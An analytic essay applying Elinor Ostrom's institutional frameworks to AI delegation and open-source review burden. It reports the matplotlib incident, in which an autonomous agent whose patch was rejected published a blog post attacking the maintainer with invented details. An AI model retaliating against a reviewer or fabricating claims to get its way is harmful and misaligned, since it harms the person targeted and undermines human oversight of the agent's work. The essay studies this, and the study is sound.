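# Ostrom's institutional and social-ecological frameworks as tools for studying AI delegation

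## Ostrom's research programme and the problem of individually controlled AI

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people govern the things they share, such as fishing grounds, forests and irrigation canals. She and her colleagues at Indiana University built two frameworks for explaining why some groups sustain a shared resource while others ruin it. The institutional analysis and development (IAD) framework dates from the early 1980s, and the social-ecological systems (SES) framework grew out of it in 2007. Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work and was the first woman to win it.

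A similar puzzle now arises with AI delegation, which means handing a task that a person used to do to an AI system acting on behalf of that person or an organization. Even if every such system does exactly what its user wants, their combined effect can wear down something that all the users need. For example, a volunteer-run software project might accept proposed changes from anyone. A programmer can have an AI agent write and submit a fix with a few minutes' effort, and a maintainer, the person who reviews and accepts changes, then has to read it. One submission does no harm, but several hundred a week can take up the maintainers' evenings. If the maintainers quit, everyone who relies on the software loses, including the programmers whose agents followed their instructions.

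### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a much broader argument of this kind, without the sudden seizure of control that many accounts of AI catastrophe involve. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to run them. A state that depends on its citizens' labor, for example, has a reason to give them a say. As AI systems take over the labor and the thinking, that reason weakens without anyone choosing to weaken it.

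In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) summarises the scenario in which people lose first their jobs and then their part in economic decisions, AI-generated material comes to steer culture, and an AI-run bureaucracy governs effectively without democratic participation. Losses in one area make resistance harder in the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions will not prevent this, partly because many AI systems work for companies and agencies, which may serve human interests less faithfully once they no longer need humans.

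In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter doubted that such a failure was plausible if developers could make each system follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost. Another reasoned that people want to avoid bad outcomes, and that a user with a capable and loyal assistant can ask what is coming and what to do about it. The answer may include new ways of coordinating with other people. If the user still ends up miserable, the commenter argued, the assistant was presumably not serving the user. The same commenter acknowledged that this argument is weaker when a person's preferences conflict. Someone may want a good future but also want to avoid causing trouble, and an assistant that honors the second wish is still following its user's preferences even if the outcome is bad.

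The objection is strong, but it leaves a large problem unaddressed even if preferences are consistent. An assistant can tell a programmer that everyone would gain if everyone submitted less, but it cannot make the others submit less. Ostrom spent much of her career studying whether people in that position reach an agreement and keep to it.

Jedlička similarly objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a little harsh on Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss ways of slowing the process, though they add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. But Jedlička is right that people sometimes organize against a shared loss, and a forecast should include some account of when they do.

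### Common-pool resources and Hardin's prediction

The political scientists Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent sorted goods by two properties. *Subtractability* is how much one person's use leaves less for others. The difficulty of *exclusion* is how hard it is to keep people from using the good. Both run from low to high, so the boundaries between the four boxes below are not sharp.

| | Easy to exclude people | Hard to exclude people |
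|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private goods: food, clothing | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, groundwater |
| **Use leaves about as much for others** | Toll goods: theaters, private clubs | Public goods: knowledge, weather forecasts |

A resource is common-pool if it is hard to exclude users and one person's use leaves less for others. The term applies regardless of who owns the resource, which may be a government, a company, a village or no one.

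In the software example, the code is close to a public good, since copying it does not use it up. The maintainers' attention is the common-pool resource. An hour spent on one submission is unavailable for the others, and a project cannot shut out strangers without losing their help. Ostrom did not write about AI agents, so this classification is an extrapolation from her categories. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, notes that the Ostroms treated the nature of a good as intrinsic, but suggests that technology can partly change it. AI delegation seems to support his view. When a patch took someone a weekend to write, the effort limited how many arrived. If AI removes that limit, attention that had been ample can become scarce even though the project has not changed.

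The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the classic prediction for such resources in 1968. In his example, herders share a pasture open to all. Each gets the whole benefit of adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Dietz and Ostrom (2002) explain in *The Drama of the Commons* that if a herder holds back and the neighbors don't, the resource still collapses and the herder has lost a short-term share. They add that this logic depends on assumptions about people's motives, the rules in force and the character of the resource.

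Hardin later narrowed the claim. Writing for Econlib, an economics website, he said that an "unmanaged" commons inevitably ends in ruin. He conceded a good deal with that word, because it leaves open who might manage the commons. Many readers had assumed that a government must step in from outside.

Ostrom's team screened more than 500 studies by anthropologists, historians, engineers and others to find the few that recorded comparable facts about users, rules and the state of the resource. Among 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and 11 had no organization. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. Self-organization, in which users devise and enforce their own rules, was common in these cases but far from universal. The proportions are a poor guide to how a new commons will fare, because the team could include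 only places that some scholar had already chosen to describe in detail.

### Framework, theory and model

The successful groups had built institutions. Ostrom uses the word to mean the rules, norms and shared strategies that people use to organise repeated interactions, rather than bodies such as universities or banks. For example, a fishing village's understanding that boats draw lots for the best spots is an institution, even if nobody has written it down.

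To study institutions across very different settings, Ostrom separated three kinds of intellectual tool that scholars often mix up:

- A **framework** is an organized list of the factors to examine. IAD is an example.
- A **theory** adds assumptions about which factors matter and how they work. Noncooperative game theory, applied to a commons, adds the assumption that users act independently and that each seeks the highest return for himself or herself.
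- A **model** makes the assumptions precise enough to yield an exact prediction about a limited set of variables.

Several theories can fit one framework. Ostrom (2011), in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, found that assuming fully informed, self-interested actors works well for repeated commodity auctions with secure property rights. For less clear situations, she preferred to assume fallible learners who differ in how much they care about others and about keeping promises.

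Her laboratory work with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker supplies a model. Eight players each receive *e* tokens a round. A token placed in Market 1 earns a fixed return *w*. Market 2 is the commons. Its total yield *F* depends on the total number of tokens *X* that the group puts in, and each player *i* receives a share in proportion to his or her own tokens, *xᵢ*. For anyone who uses the commons, the payoff is

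*uᵢ = w(e − xᵢ) + (xᵢ / X) · F(X)*

The experimenters made *F* a quadratic, *aX − bX²*, so that it rises and then falls. If each of *n* players chooses the best *xᵢ* given what the others do, the total comes to *n(a − w) / ((n + 1)b)*. The total that earns the most for the group is *(a − w) / (2b)*, so the players overuse the commons by a factor of *2n / (n + 1)*. With the experiment's eight players, the factor is 16/9, with a predicted total of 64 tokens against a group optimum of 36. At 64 tokens the group keeps about 40 percent of the extra earnings that the commons could have provided over Market 1. In general, this share is *4n / (n + 1)²*, which shrinks toward zero as the number of users grows.

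Players who could not talk did even worse than this and put in more than 64 tokens. When the experimenters then let them talk face to face between rounds, joint returns rose sharply, although the theory predicts that talk should change nothing because nobody enforces the promises. Groups that talked and chose to set up their own system of fines reached 90 percent of the best possible return, even after subtracting the fines. Ostrom reports that outcomes in the field improve when people have repeated opportunities to meet, but usually not after only a few meetings.

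### From 1982 to the SES framework

IAD took shape over three decades. Larry Kiser and Ostrom published an early version in their 1982 essay "The Three Worlds of Action". They wanted to explain both people's behavior and the setting in which people choose, including the rules that produce that setting. Much social science took the setting as given and predicted only the behavior inside it.

Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* applied this approach to shared natural resources. She criticized analysts who treated every collective problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people who cannot make a deal each do better by betraying the other, though both would gain from cooperating. Herders, unlike prisoners whom the police deliberately keep apart, can talk to each other. She also objected to assuming that one level of analysis is enough and that reaching and enforcing agreements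 takes negligible time, effort or money.

During a sabbatical in 1988, Ostrom looked for specific rules that went with success across all the cases. She gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place, so the book instead describes broader regularities, which she called design principles.

*Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005) set out IAD in the form that later accounts reproduce. By then Ostrom was working with ecologists, and many of them found the framework of little use. Ostrom recalls that it divided the social world into many variables but put everything ecological under one term, "the biophysical world". Her 2007 paper on the SES framework divided the ecological side too, with separate headings for the resource system and the units people take from it, alongside the governance system and the users. In 2009 she published a set of ten variables that field studies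 had linked to users organizing themselves. Colleagues later replaced "users" with the wider term "actors", since people who never use a resource can also affect it.

Ostrom expected scholars to keep using IAD alone where ecological variables matter little, and to turn to SES where the attributes of the resource strongly affect what people do. By analogy, IAD may be enough for studying a company's rules for its own AI agents. SES seems better suited to studying maintainers' attention, because that attention can run out and recovers slowly.

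### The layout of IAD

In words, the IAD diagram runs as follows:

> **External conditions → action situation → interactions → outcomes → evaluation → feedback** to the external conditions and the action situation

The external conditions fall into three groups. *Biophysical conditions* are the physical facts, which for the software project would include how long a review takes and how fast an agent can write a patch. *Attributes of the community* include trust, shared understandings and past dealings. *Rules-in-use* are the rules participants would cite when explaining and justifying their actions to one another.

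These conditions shape the action situation, the setting in which participants in positions choose actions and jointly produce outcomes. In the project, the interactions are contributors submitting work and maintainers reviewing, rejecting or ignoring it. The outcomes might be better code, a growing backlog or a maintainer's resignation. Events elsewhere also affect the project, such as an employer starting to reward staff for open-source submissions.

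Participants then judge the results and may change their own behavior or the rules in response. McGinnis points out that this learning depends on what people can observe and process. When people delegate to AI, learning could fail at this step, because a contributor who never sees the backlog cannot respond to it.

Outside analysts can also evaluate the results, and Ostrom discusses six criteria for doing so. The right-hand column below applies them to the software example, which is not hers.

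| Criterion | What it concerns | Applied to AI-written submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Economic efficiency | The size of net benefits | Do the accepted fixes justify the hours of review? |
| Fiscal equivalence | Whether those who benefit bear the cost | Do the people who submit most also help to review? |
| Redistributional equity | Benefits for poorer or needier people | Can newcomers without paid AI tools still take part? |
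| Accountability | Whether officials answer to those they serve | Can contributors challenge a maintainer's decision? |
| Conformance to local values | Whether results fit what participants care about | Does honesty about AI use pay, or does hiding it? |
| Sustainability | Whether arrangements can adapt to change | Can the review system cope if submissions triple? |

The criteria can conflict. Under the standard principle of efficient pricing, users should pay the cost that their use adds. A review fee would follow that principle and suit a case in which writing a patch takes almost no effort but reading it takes as much as ever. But the fee would also drive away students and hobbyists. IAD contains no formula for weighing the gain in efficiency against the loss of these contributors.

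### What would make a framework useful here

No observation could show the IAD framework to be true or false. When talk improved the players' returns, the result counted against a theory's assumption that unenforced promises don't matter. The framework's list of actors, actions, information and payoffs described the silent and talking groups equally well, because it included no claim about how talk affects play.

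Because the IAD framework cannot be refuted, an analyst can sort any account of AI under its headings without explaining anything. The framework is worth using if it leads people to record a factor they would have overlooked, or if it lets them test rival theories against each other on the same cases.

The dispute over gradual disempowerment would be a fair test of Ostrom's approach. One theory is that users with capable and loyal assistants will notice a shared loss and organize to stop it. A rival theory, in the spirit of Kulveit and colleagues, is that these users will continue to lose influence. Ostrom reports that field and laboratory research strongly supports the prediction that people overuse a shared resource when they cannot communicate or have no part in decisions that could change open access. A researcher could therefore compare software projects whose contributors have equally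 good assistants but differ in whether they can meet and change the rules. If the shared resource holds up in both groups, the first theory gains support. If it holds up only where contributors can meet and change the rules, good assistants were not enough by themselves. Even a clear result would carry over poorly to a national economy, where most of the people affected by one another's delegation will never meet.

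## Is an AI agent a participant or a tool in an action situation?

To compare software projects in this way, a researcher has to decide who counts as a contributor. This is easy when a person writes and submits a patch, but harder when an AI agent finds the bug, writes the patch, submits it under its own account name and answers the reviewer. The contributor could be the agent, the person who started it, or both together. IAD separates participants from the technology they use, and Ostrom never had to decide which category an AI agent belongs in.

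### The seven parts of an action situation

A dispute from February 2026 shows why the choice matters. An agent using the account crabby-rathbun submitted a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model work on a user's computer with little supervision. Willison (2026) notes that the agent was responding to a problem labeled "Good first issue", which projects use to mark easy tasks for newcomers.

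Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. According to DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, he said the task was "intended for human contributors", and about 30 minutes later the agent replied with a link to a blog post. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

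Ostrom divides any action situation into seven parts and lists questions to ask about each part when studying how people harvest a natural resource. The right-hand column extends her scheme to the matplotlib dispute.

| Part | Question about a natural resource | The matplotlib dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Who harvests, and how many are they? | The maintainer, the person who set up the agent, and perhaps the agent |
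| Positions | Are there members, guards, a chair? | Contributor and maintainer |
| Allowable actions | Which harvesting technologies do people use? | Submitting, reviewing, closing, replying |
| Potential outcomes | What chain of events links actions to results? | Better code, lost hours, a damaged reputation |
| Control over choice | Do users act on their own initiative or confer first? | Anyone may submit, but only maintainers may accept |
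| Information | What do users know about the resource and one another? | The maintainer did not know who ran the agent |
| Costs and benefits | How costly is each action to each type of user? | Little effort to submit, a volunteer's time to review |

Actors and positions have separate rows because people move in and out of positions. Ostrom (2005) describes positions as "anonymous slots". A legislative committee might have 20 participants but only two positions, chair and member. A position's *standing* is the set of actions its holder may take and the limits on those actions. The matplotlib dispute was partly about whether an AI agent may hold the contributor position. But a project's rule on this, such as a ban on fully autonomous agents, does not determine how an analyst should classify an agent that appears anyway.

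### What counts as an actor

Ostrom defines participants as "decision-making entities" that hold a position and can select from a set of alternative actions. The definition does not mention human beings. To predict what an actor will do, an analyst makes assumptions about four things:

- the resources that the actor brings to the situation
- the value that the actor places on outcomes and on actions
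- how the actor acquires, processes, retains and uses information
- the process by which the actor selects a course of action

An analyst could fill in all four for the matplotlib agent. Its operator, the person who set it up, later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the details. The agent's resources were a virtual machine and its own accounts. A configuration file supplied something like values, including instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. Files carried its memory from one session to the next. The operator switched between language models from several companies, and these models selected the agent's actions.

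Ostrom defines action more strictly, as behavior to which the acting individual or group attaches "a subjective and instrumental meaning". The blog post seems instrumental enough, since it reads as an attempt to get the change accepted. But the definition also requires that the post meant something to the agent, and a log of the agent's outputs cannot show whether it did.

Ostrom also accepts firms, nations and voluntary associations as participants, and a firm has no experiences of its own either. But she treats "the firm" as shorthand for people making decisions in a lattice of situations inside it, and those people supply the meaning. An AI agent has no such people inside it. Her examples show that a participant need not be a single human being, but not that a participant can exist without any human beings. Ostrom writes that without humans who make decisions, there is only the biophysical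 world to explain.

For some purposes, however, what an actor thinks or intends hardly matters. Ostrom describes a model by Gode and Sunder in which "zero intelligence traders" reached efficient outcomes as long as seven essential market rules constrained them, so the efficiency came from the rules rather than the traders' intelligence. An analyst predicting the efficiency of such a market need not decide whether the traders mean anything by their bids.

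### Three ways to code an agent

Ostrom proposed none of the three codings below, though each builds on something in IAD.

An AI agent can be coded as a **tool**. Ostrom's questions about allowable actions include whether people cut timber with chainsaws. A chainsaw changes how much timber a person can take, but analysts don't count it as a forest user. On this coding, an AI agent changes what its *principal*, the person or organization it acts for, can do, but the principal makes every choice that matters. *Governance by Design*, a 2026 paper on institutions for AI agents, compares existing AI governance frameworks and concludes that all of them treat agents as tools that humans deploy.

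The coding works well for software with little discretion. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of trading programs that execute a fixed strategy. It argues that however many of these programs interact, the result is a society of the firms that run them.

The matplotlib agent had more discretion than that. Unlike a chainsaw, it could choose what to work on and respond to people who objected. Its operator told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and, when it reported comments, usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". According to the operator, nobody told it to write about the maintainer.

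Coding AI agents as tools also captures little of what happens when both sides delegate. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-generated submissions received no review, and automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing that took place. If one agent submits a change and another approves it, coding both as tools leaves two people as the participants, and neither is making a choice at the time.

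An AI agent could be treated as a delegate. In McGinnis's guide to IAD, the individuals in an action situation act on their own or as agents of organizations. A company's coding agent could hold the contributor position on the company's behalf. The company is then the participant, and the analyst can study a linked situation inside it to find out who wrote the agent's instructions and who was supposed to check its work.

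This suits companies better than hobbyists. Ostrom takes her account of corporate actors from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who assumes that employment contracts neutralize the private preferences of staff. An AI agent has no job to lose, so training and instructions have to take the place of the contract, and they do so imperfectly. The matplotlib operator was, as far as anyone knows, one person. Scharpf's wider category, the composite actor, requires individuals who intend to produce something jointly, and one person using a piece of software is a doubtful example.

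The link between principal and agent is also hard to study in practice because it leaves a poor record. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines the documentation of four coding agents and 18 policy documents from seven providers. One provider's terms make the user responsible for evaluating every suggestion, but its documentation describes a product that evaluates suggestions itself and records the result as an approval. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation that would record whether the user had done the evaluation the terms require. Their evidence covers only what companies publish, so developers may check more than the documents show. Claims that something is absent are also easy to get wrong, and independent readers refuted five of the eight that the study had made.

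An AI agent is a participant in an action situation. In *When Bots Join the Team*, Shi and Gong (2026) class an AI system as an agent rather than a tool if it acts visibly and autonomously in the project's shared space and has a stable name that other people can use. By this test, an assistant that completes lines of code on someone's screen is a tool, and crabby-rathbun is an agent.

Shi and Gong followed 2,991 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, for two years before and after each project adopted its first bot. After adoption, the same people worked together more often, contributors referred to specific bots more, and there were fewer disputes in which people repeatedly overwrote one another's work. The increase in references was almost inevitable, since a project without bots has few to discuss. The fall in conflict is more interesting, but the study had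 no comparison group of projects without bots, and Shi and Gong do not claim that the bots caused it. The bots also followed fixed rules, and much of their value may have come from being predictable.

*Institutional AI* (2026) goes further and makes AI agents the parties that institutional rules govern. It draws on an earlier method called MAIA, which turned IAD into executable simulations. MAIA is a weaker precedent for treating AI agents as participants than it looks, because a program in a social simulation usually stands in for a person, whereas an agent that submits real patches is part of what the analyst has to explain.

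Some legal scholars want a similar status for agents in law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law imposes duties on persons, so telling AI systems to follow it currently makes little sense. It proposes making AI agents "legal actors" that bear duties without becoming persons. *Law-Following AI* adds that the law should require AI agents to be designed to obey these duties. An analyst can therefore code an agent as a participant without holding that it is a person.

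Companies may use the participant coding to shift blame. California has blocked one version of this. A law that took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Other defenses remain available. Two industry groups objected that the bill was premature and would stifle innovation, according to a California Assembly analysis. Because the law bars this defense even if the AI did act autonomously, a court can assign liability without deciding whether the agent is a participant or a tool.

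### The test of methodological individualism

McGinnis describes IAD as grounded in *methodological individualism*, the presumption that institutions are best understood as the work of individual humans, acting alone or together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* quotes the sociologist Max Weber's reason for it. Weber did not object to talking about states and companies as if they had plans, but he held that only individual persons can be treated as agents of "subjectively understandable action". An explanation should therefore end with what particular people did and why.

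The tool coding seems to pass this test easily, since it leaves only people in the situation. But the matplotlib operator only set up the agent, gave it a general aim and sent replies of five to ten words. Those acts explain why an agent was acting on its own in open-source software, but not why it wrote an essay about this maintainer's character. When a firm's behavior is unexplained in this way, an analyst can examine the reasons of the people inside it. This agent contained only a language model and a configuration file, which the agent may have partly rewritten itself.

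For the narrow purpose of explaining an exchange, coding the AI agent as a participant seems better than coding its behavior as a biophysical condition, like a flood or storm. Unlike a storm, the agent responded to what the maintainer wrote, and he had to consider how it would respond next. IAD uses the action situation to study this kind of mutual dependence. A strict individualist could still consistently classify the agent's behavior as a biophysical condition.

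Saying that agents can build institutions is a bigger step, and it is the claim that methodological individualism most directly rules out. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a large group of agents that developed shared conventions nobody had assigned to them. If shared conventions count as institutions when people develop them, an analyst needs a reason not to call these conventions institutions too. Weber's reason would be that the conventions meant nothing to the agents, but we again cannot tell from the logs whether that is true.

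### Copies, replacements and shared models

Ostrom lists the number of participants as a particularly important variable. People are usually easy to count, but how we count agents can drastically change a prediction, as it does in the laboratory model of a commons.

Suppose ten people each run ten agents that draw on the same resource. If each person's agents work together for that person's total return, the model has ten players, and they keep about 33 percent of the extra earnings that the commons could provide. If the same agents each pursue only the return on their own task, the model has 100 players, and they keep about 4 percent.

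Lee and colleagues propose counting an agent separately if it can pursue its objective even when this conflicts with the objectives of other agents or of the whole system. In a coding system where one agent plans, one writes and one reviews, none of them can do this, so the system counts as one unit. An agent can pass this test without having any interests of its own, because its objective may come from a user.

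The opposite problem arises when agents that appear to be rivals run on the same model. Ostrom, again following Scharpf, distinguishes a team from a set of people who merely share characteristics, such as "the urban voter". Agents built on one model resemble the second group, because knowing how one behaves helps to predict the rest even though they have not agreed on anything.

Similarity among agents would not by itself prevent overuse of a commons. In the laboratory model, identical players who each take the others' choices as fixed still overuse the resource. They would reach the best result for the group only if each reasoned that all the others would choose as it did. Shared models also make review less reliable. Törnberg warns that agreement among agents with the same underlying model may provide little independent evidence, because they can make the same mistakes. Three approvals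 from such reviewers may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

Copying or replacing an agent also affects its promises. Ostrom notes that people choose different strategies depending on whether a situation will occur once, a known number of times or indefinitely. A promise to submit less next month has value if the party that made it will still be there. According to its configuration file, the matplotlib agent started each session fresh and its files were its memory. An operator can edit such files, replace the model or start a second copy, and it is then unclear who, if anyone, is still bound by what the agent said.

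### Törnberg's case for identifiable operators

Törnberg bases his argument about accountability on these features. Human institutions often rely on persistent identities, reputations and reciprocity. An agent that an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure has less reason to protect its reputation and is harder to penalize effectively. Accountability should therefore rest with identifiable human or organizational operators, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

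Törnberg applies the idea to scientific publishing, where AI can produce papers faster than anyone can review them. Operators would earn credits by providing adequate reviews and spend them when their agents submit work. A software project could use the same scheme, so that someone whose agents submit 50 patches would have to do a corresponding amount of review. Törnberg acknowledges that credits could encourage superficial reviews and collusion, or keep newcomers out. He also declares an interest, since he runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that holds persistent operators accountable. He considers it an open question whether such rules work on agents, and proposes testing them in experiments on matched agent populations.

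Törnberg underplays the drawbacks of requiring operators to identify themselves. Many open-source projects have accepted good patches from people they know only by a username, and the requirement could also apply to these contributors. It also raises a fairness problem. Farrag and Saber recall the idea of a *moral crumple zone*, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. A hobbyist who runs a company's model may be in that position. California's list of developers, modifiers and users is fairer because it extends beyond the person closest to the accident.

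Even so, Törnberg's conclusion that people are responsible is more convincing than making the agent answerable. The operator can pay for damage, can turn the agent off, and still exists after the agent's files are gone. Holding people responsible doesn't require seeing agents as tools. Törnberg himself treats agents as participants when explaining what happens, describing populations of them that cooperate and divide up work.

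### The matplotlib dispute under each coding

| | Tool | Delegate | Participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actors** | Two: operator and maintainer | Two, plus a linked situation between operator and agent | Three: operator, agent and maintainer |
| **Who can be sanctioned** | The operator | The operator, who can in turn correct the agent | The agent's account, and separately the operator |
| **Remedy that appears** | Require a responsible person behind each submission | Require supervision and approval by the principal | Block the account, or give agents rules they can follow |

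If the agent is coded as a tool, then the operator submitted the patch and published the attack. Matplotlib already had a policy for this case, which required new code to have a human who could demonstrate an understanding of the change. But Shambaugh wrote that although whoever deploys an agent is responsible in theory, in practice it was impossible to find out whose computer it was running on. The operator eventually came forward anonymously, so this coding identified someone to sanction, but the maintainers could not reach that person.

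An analyst who codes the agent as a delegate will look at how the operator and agent dealt with each other. The operator says that nobody reviewed the post before it went up. When the agent reported the hostile reaction, the operator told it "you should act more professional", and then left it running for six days after the attack. The natural remedy is a duty to supervise, perhaps with a rule that a person must approve anything an agent publishes about someone else. An analyst who had coded the agent as a tool, like a chainsaw, could have missed this because they would not have thought to look at the operator's messages to it.

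If we treat the agent as a participant, the exchange in the thread becomes evidence about norms. Shambaugh wrote his reply there mostly to help future agents that might read the page understand how to behave. The agent later published an apology and made no further attacks, though it went on submitting changes to other projects. It is hard to say whether the criticism, the operator's message or chance led to this change. A block can stop an account from acting without deterring anything, and the operator can open another account. Shi and Gong, who favor treating bots as participants, concede that nobody can sanction a bot the way people sanction one another.

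The choice also depends on facts that remain uncertain. Shambaugh, a well-informed victim, guesses there is a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Coding the agent as a tool is probably enough if the operator ordered the post, and the case has no AI agent to code if a human was pretending to be one.

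### Should the analyst's question decide?

Ostrom addressed the similar problem of how to count participants, and her answer was that it depends on what the analyst wants to know. In her example, the card game bridge has four participants when the analyst is studying how players communicate during the bidding, but two, each a team, when the analyst is studying how moves lead to a final score.

The same approach works for much of AI delegation. A researcher who asks why submissions to a project tripled can treat agents as a technology that made submitting easier. Treating the agent as a participant helps explain why a rejected patch turned into a public quarrel. If the question is who should compensate the maintainer, the agent's inner workings matter less than who built it and who deployed it.

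The bridge example shows how an analyst can group participants, but not what can count as a participant, because all four players choose their own bids however they are grouped. An analyst cannot turn a spell-checker into a participant by asking a different question. To be a participant, software must at least select among alternatives in a way that affects what others do next. The analyst can therefore code an AI system to suit the question being studied, but only in ways that the nature of the system allows.

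A study that may code an AI agent in more than one way should record the account, the operator and the model for each submission. Account names alone are not enough, because one operator can have many accounts and many operators can share a model. Only the account is reliably public, though, and in the matplotlib case the operator's name is still unknown.

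## The seven types of rules and what happens when no rule exists

Two Matplotlib rules applied to the agent's submission. One kept easy tasks for human newcomers, and the other required a human who could demonstrate an understanding of the change. Either was enough to turn the agent away, but the first limits who may take on a task, while the second limits what anyone may submit.

Ostrom sorts rules by which part of the action situation they change most directly. An action situation has seven parts, so there are seven types of rules. She also considered grouping rules by whether they require, permit or forbid something, but this would achieve little because an analyst can rewrite any rule from one form into another. For example, letting only members fish is the same rule as forbidding everyone else to fish. Grouping rules by penalty would show which offenses carry a long prison sentence,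 but not what the rules are about. Ostrom wanted a system that would help people who dislike an outcome work out which rules to change.

*'Team-in-the-loop'* (2023) proposes using Ostrom's rule types to map and measure AI's effects in particular settings, but says the method needs refinement and more worked examples.

### What each type of rule does

*Position rules* create the positions that people hold, such as member, judge or maintainer, and may set how many people can hold each one. The laboratory commons game had a single position, which all eight players held.

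*Boundary rules* determine who is eligible for a position, how eligible people enter it and how they leave. Entry can be open, by invitation, by competition or compulsory, as with jury service. Exit rules can matter just as much. Ostrom cites several experiments on repeated two-player dilemmas in which the ability to walk away greatly affected how often people cooperated.

*Choice rules* specify what the holder of a position must, must not or may do at a particular point. They often depend on earlier events or on the state of the world. For example, a power-plant employee might be allowed to open a turbine only when the water is above a certain level.

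*Aggregation rules* determine whose agreement an action needs. They range from letting any one person call an ambulance to requiring a bank clerk and a customer to each supply a key to open a safe-deposit box.

*Information rules* govern who may or must tell what to whom, how accurately, and in what language or form. *Payoff rules* attach rewards or penalties to actions or results. Examples include pay scales and fines that rise with each offense.

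*Scope rules* limit the outcomes people may bring about but let them choose the means. Universities, for instance, tend to judge professors by what they publish, because rules about how to do research would violate academic freedom. Ostrom found far fewer scope rules than choice rules, perhaps partly because regulators find it harder to measure performance than to tell whether someone did something forbidden.

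A rule that fits none of the other five types is a choice rule if it is about an action and a scope rule if it is about an outcome. Ostrom's test can be hard to apply. For example, the textbook *Sustaining the Commons v2.0* describes a Native American custom under which nobody may start fishing for salmon until the chief has caught and dried the first one. The textbook calls this a scope rule, but starting to fish is an action, so the test would seem to make it a choice rule.

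### The default conditions

No community has a rule for everything, so Ostrom defines a default condition for each type of rule. The default describes that part of the situation when no rule governs it. The last column below is an extrapolation of her defaults to a software project.

| Rule type | Part it changes | Default condition | A software project at the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Positions | One position exists | Everyone is a contributor and nobody is a maintainer |
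| Boundary | Participants | Anyone can hold the position | Any person can join, and perhaps any agent |
| Choice | Actions | Each player can take any physically possible action | People submit whatever they like, as often as they can |
| Aggregation | Control | Players act independently, and physical facts combine their moves into outcomes | Anyone can change the shared code, and the latest edit stands |
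| Information | Information | Each player can communicate anything by any available channel | People can describe how they wrote a patch, or not |
| Payoff | Costs and benefits | Players keep any outcome they can physically obtain and defend | Contributors keep the credit and owe nothing for the review |
| Scope | Outcomes | Each player can affect any state of the world that is physically possible | A patch can alter any part of the program, and the backlog has no limit |

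These defaults assume that people are free to do whatever no rule forbids. Ostrom associates this assumption with common-law systems, whereas under Roman law, she says, most things are forbidden unless a rule permits them. An analyst would need different defaults to study an organization that forbids most things unless a rule permits them, such as a bank that lets staff install only approved software.

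If all seven parts are at their defaults, the physical world alone determines the structure of the situation. Ostrom equates this with Thomas Hobbes's state of nature and illustrates it with a game between two farming households. Each has goods worth 10 if neither offers to trade, and 15 if they trade. But once Household 1 brings out its goods, Household 2 can snatch them, which leaves Household 1 with 5 and Household 2 with 20. Household 1 expects this and offers nothing, so both stay at 10.

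Ostrom points out that private property, the obvious remedy, requires someone to specify the rules that would create it, and she counts seven even in this small game. A position rule creates a judge alongside the traders. Two boundary rules determine who may trade and how households select the judge. Three choice rules let households trade, let victims complain, and oblige the judge to return stolen goods and confiscate the thief's own goods. An aggregation rule requires both sides to agree to an exchange. Under these rules, Household 2 would end up with nothing if it snatched, so it trades.

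### Why rules form a configuration

Changing a single word could undo this result. If the judge *may* punish thieves instead of being obliged to, and Household 2 is headed by the judge's brother, snatching might become worthwhile again, even though the other six rules are unchanged. Ostrom calls a set of rules a *configuration* for this reason. She writes in her 2011 overview that the effect of changing one rule may depend on the other rules in use.

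A single rule can also affect parts of the situation that it doesn't directly regulate. New York's requirement that taxis display a medallion purchased from the city is a boundary rule, but limiting the number of medallions also raises drivers' earnings and can make passengers wait longer. According to *Sustaining the Commons v2.0*, the Dutch government did the opposite around 2000, opening the taxi trade so that drivers could work anywhere in the country. It expected lower prices and better service. Drivers flocked to Amsterdam, where they fought over passengers and some taxis were burned. Many drivers didn't know the streets. After ten years, the government concluded that prices had risen and quality had fallen.

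Defaults are also part of the configuration, though people easily overlook them. Ostrom describes experiments by Grether, Isaac and Plott in which committees had to agree unanimously on how to divide airport landing slots. The researchers varied what would happen if a committee failed to agree: the existing division would stand, chance would decide, or airlines with many slots would lose some to airlines with few. This fallback strongly determined what the committees decided, even though the voting rule stayed the same. A software project also needs a fallback for submissions that no maintainer reads. It can close them after a set time, but if it never discusses the question, they stay open indefinitely.

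### When effort stops doing the work of a rule

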